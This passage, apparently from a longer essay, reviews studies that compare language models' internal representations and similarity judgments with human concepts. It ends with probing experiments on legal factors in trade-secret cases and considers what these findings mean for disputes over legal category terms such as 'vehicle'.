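A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers and transforms that list through a series of layers. Researchers can compare these internal representations with human judgments without relying on the model's answers or explanations. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for more than 40 models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's.

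They first grouped items with similar representations and compared the groups with the human categories. They measured the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings overlap no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. Models averaged about 0.45 in the input layer and about 0.55 in their best layer. BERT, a small model designed to represent text rather than generate it, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

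Shani and colleagues then measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, for instance "robin" to "bird", and compared the result with human ratings of how typical the item was. The rank correlation in the input layer was below 0.15 for most models that generate text, and 0.38 for BERT. The correlations were generally even weaker in the layers that best separated the categories. The models' representations thus separated broad categories far better than they ranked the items within each one by typicality.

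For a legal dispute, the ranking within a category matters more than the separation between categories, because people can already tell vehicles from fruit. But the typicality test is narrow. The input layer represents a word before the model has used any context, and distance from the category name is only one way a model could store typicality. Typicality also differs from membership, as people's judgments of bats and birds show, so a weak correlation with typicality does not mean that a model would misjudge what counts as a vehicle.

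Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress meaning more than people do. Their score for each grouping is the average squared distance between the items and the centre of their group, plus the information, in bits, that an item's group gives about the item's identity. The models' groupings scored lower than the human categories, and lower is better. But the method that formed the models' groups works by reducing those same distances, so the comparison favoured the models.

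Xu and colleagues obtained more favourable results by examining representations that LLaMA3-70B formed while it worked out a word from a description. Similarities between these representations had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of pairs of concepts, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older set of word embeddings. They also predicted people's choice of the odd one out among three pictured objects 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The two studies are compatible because Xu and colleagues gave the model a description and worked examples, and mostly tested whether it could tell how alike different things are, which is easier than ranking members of the same category.

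Other researchers infer a model's conceptual structure from its answers. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Each model made 35,000 of these judgments, covering 128 objects. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map on which similar objects lie close together, and compared it with a map based on 4.7 million human judgments. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a good match. It also makes models' answers less varied, but a model can learn the average human map while losing the disagreement between people.

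Some open models with less general ability than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the human map better than it did. Models matched people better on objects that people consider typical of their category, which is discouraging for courts because disputes usually concern atypical ones. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models' ratings of 766 words with those of 20 people. Larger models came closer to people, but unevenly. Whether something is alive stood out more in the models' ratings than in people's, where spatial features stood out most.

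### Whether similar structure means a shared concept

In most of these comparisons, researchers calculate how similar each pair of objects is for people and for the model, then correlate the two lists of numbers. Tobia's 25 objects would give 300 pairs. A high correlation means that the model arranges the objects much as people do. It does not show where either draws the boundary of "vehicle", so they could still classify some objects differently.

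A low correlation also does not prove that two systems behave differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that artificial networks often performed a task equally well even when their representations differed considerably. It also found that networks with almost identical representations nearly always performed similarly. Comparisons between people and language models have not come close to that level of similarity, so the second finding does not apply to them.

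*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that, in simple networks, many different internal arrangements can compute the same function. Unless something forces a network into one arrangement, the correlation between two networks' similarity patterns can rise or fall without any change in what they do. Language models are more complicated, but nobody has shown that the problem doesn't apply to them. Similar structure is therefore modest evidence for a shared concept, and the evidence is stronger if the same model also predicts people's answers about new objects.

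The closest test of legal concepts comes from Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*. They had a language model write thousands of short passages illustrating 26 fact patterns that matter in US trade-secret cases, such as a company's failure to adopt any security measures. Human checkers agreed with the labels on 217 of 220 passages. Zhang and Ashley then trained a simple classifier to detect each pattern from the internal activity of three small models. It scored 0.998 or higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is complete separation.

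A classifier that only counted words and word pairs also did almost perfectly, so the result may reflect the wording of the passages rather than a grasp of the legal idea. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and suggest testing with passages that change the legal facts while keeping similar words. Such a test may matter because trade-secret law separates whether a secret could be reverse-engineered from whether somebody actually did it, yet in the smallest model the same internal feature was the best detector of both.

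The passages were also clear examples by design, and the study included no graded human judgments. No published study appears to have compared a model's internal representation of a disputed legal term with the yes-rates of ordinary speakers. A researcher could train a classifier on a model's internal representations of obvious vehicles and non-vehicles, then check whether its scores for canoes and wheelchairs fall in between, as people's yes-rates do. The researcher could then alter the relevant internal activity and see whether the model's answer changes, because a classifier can detect information that the model may not use when it answers.
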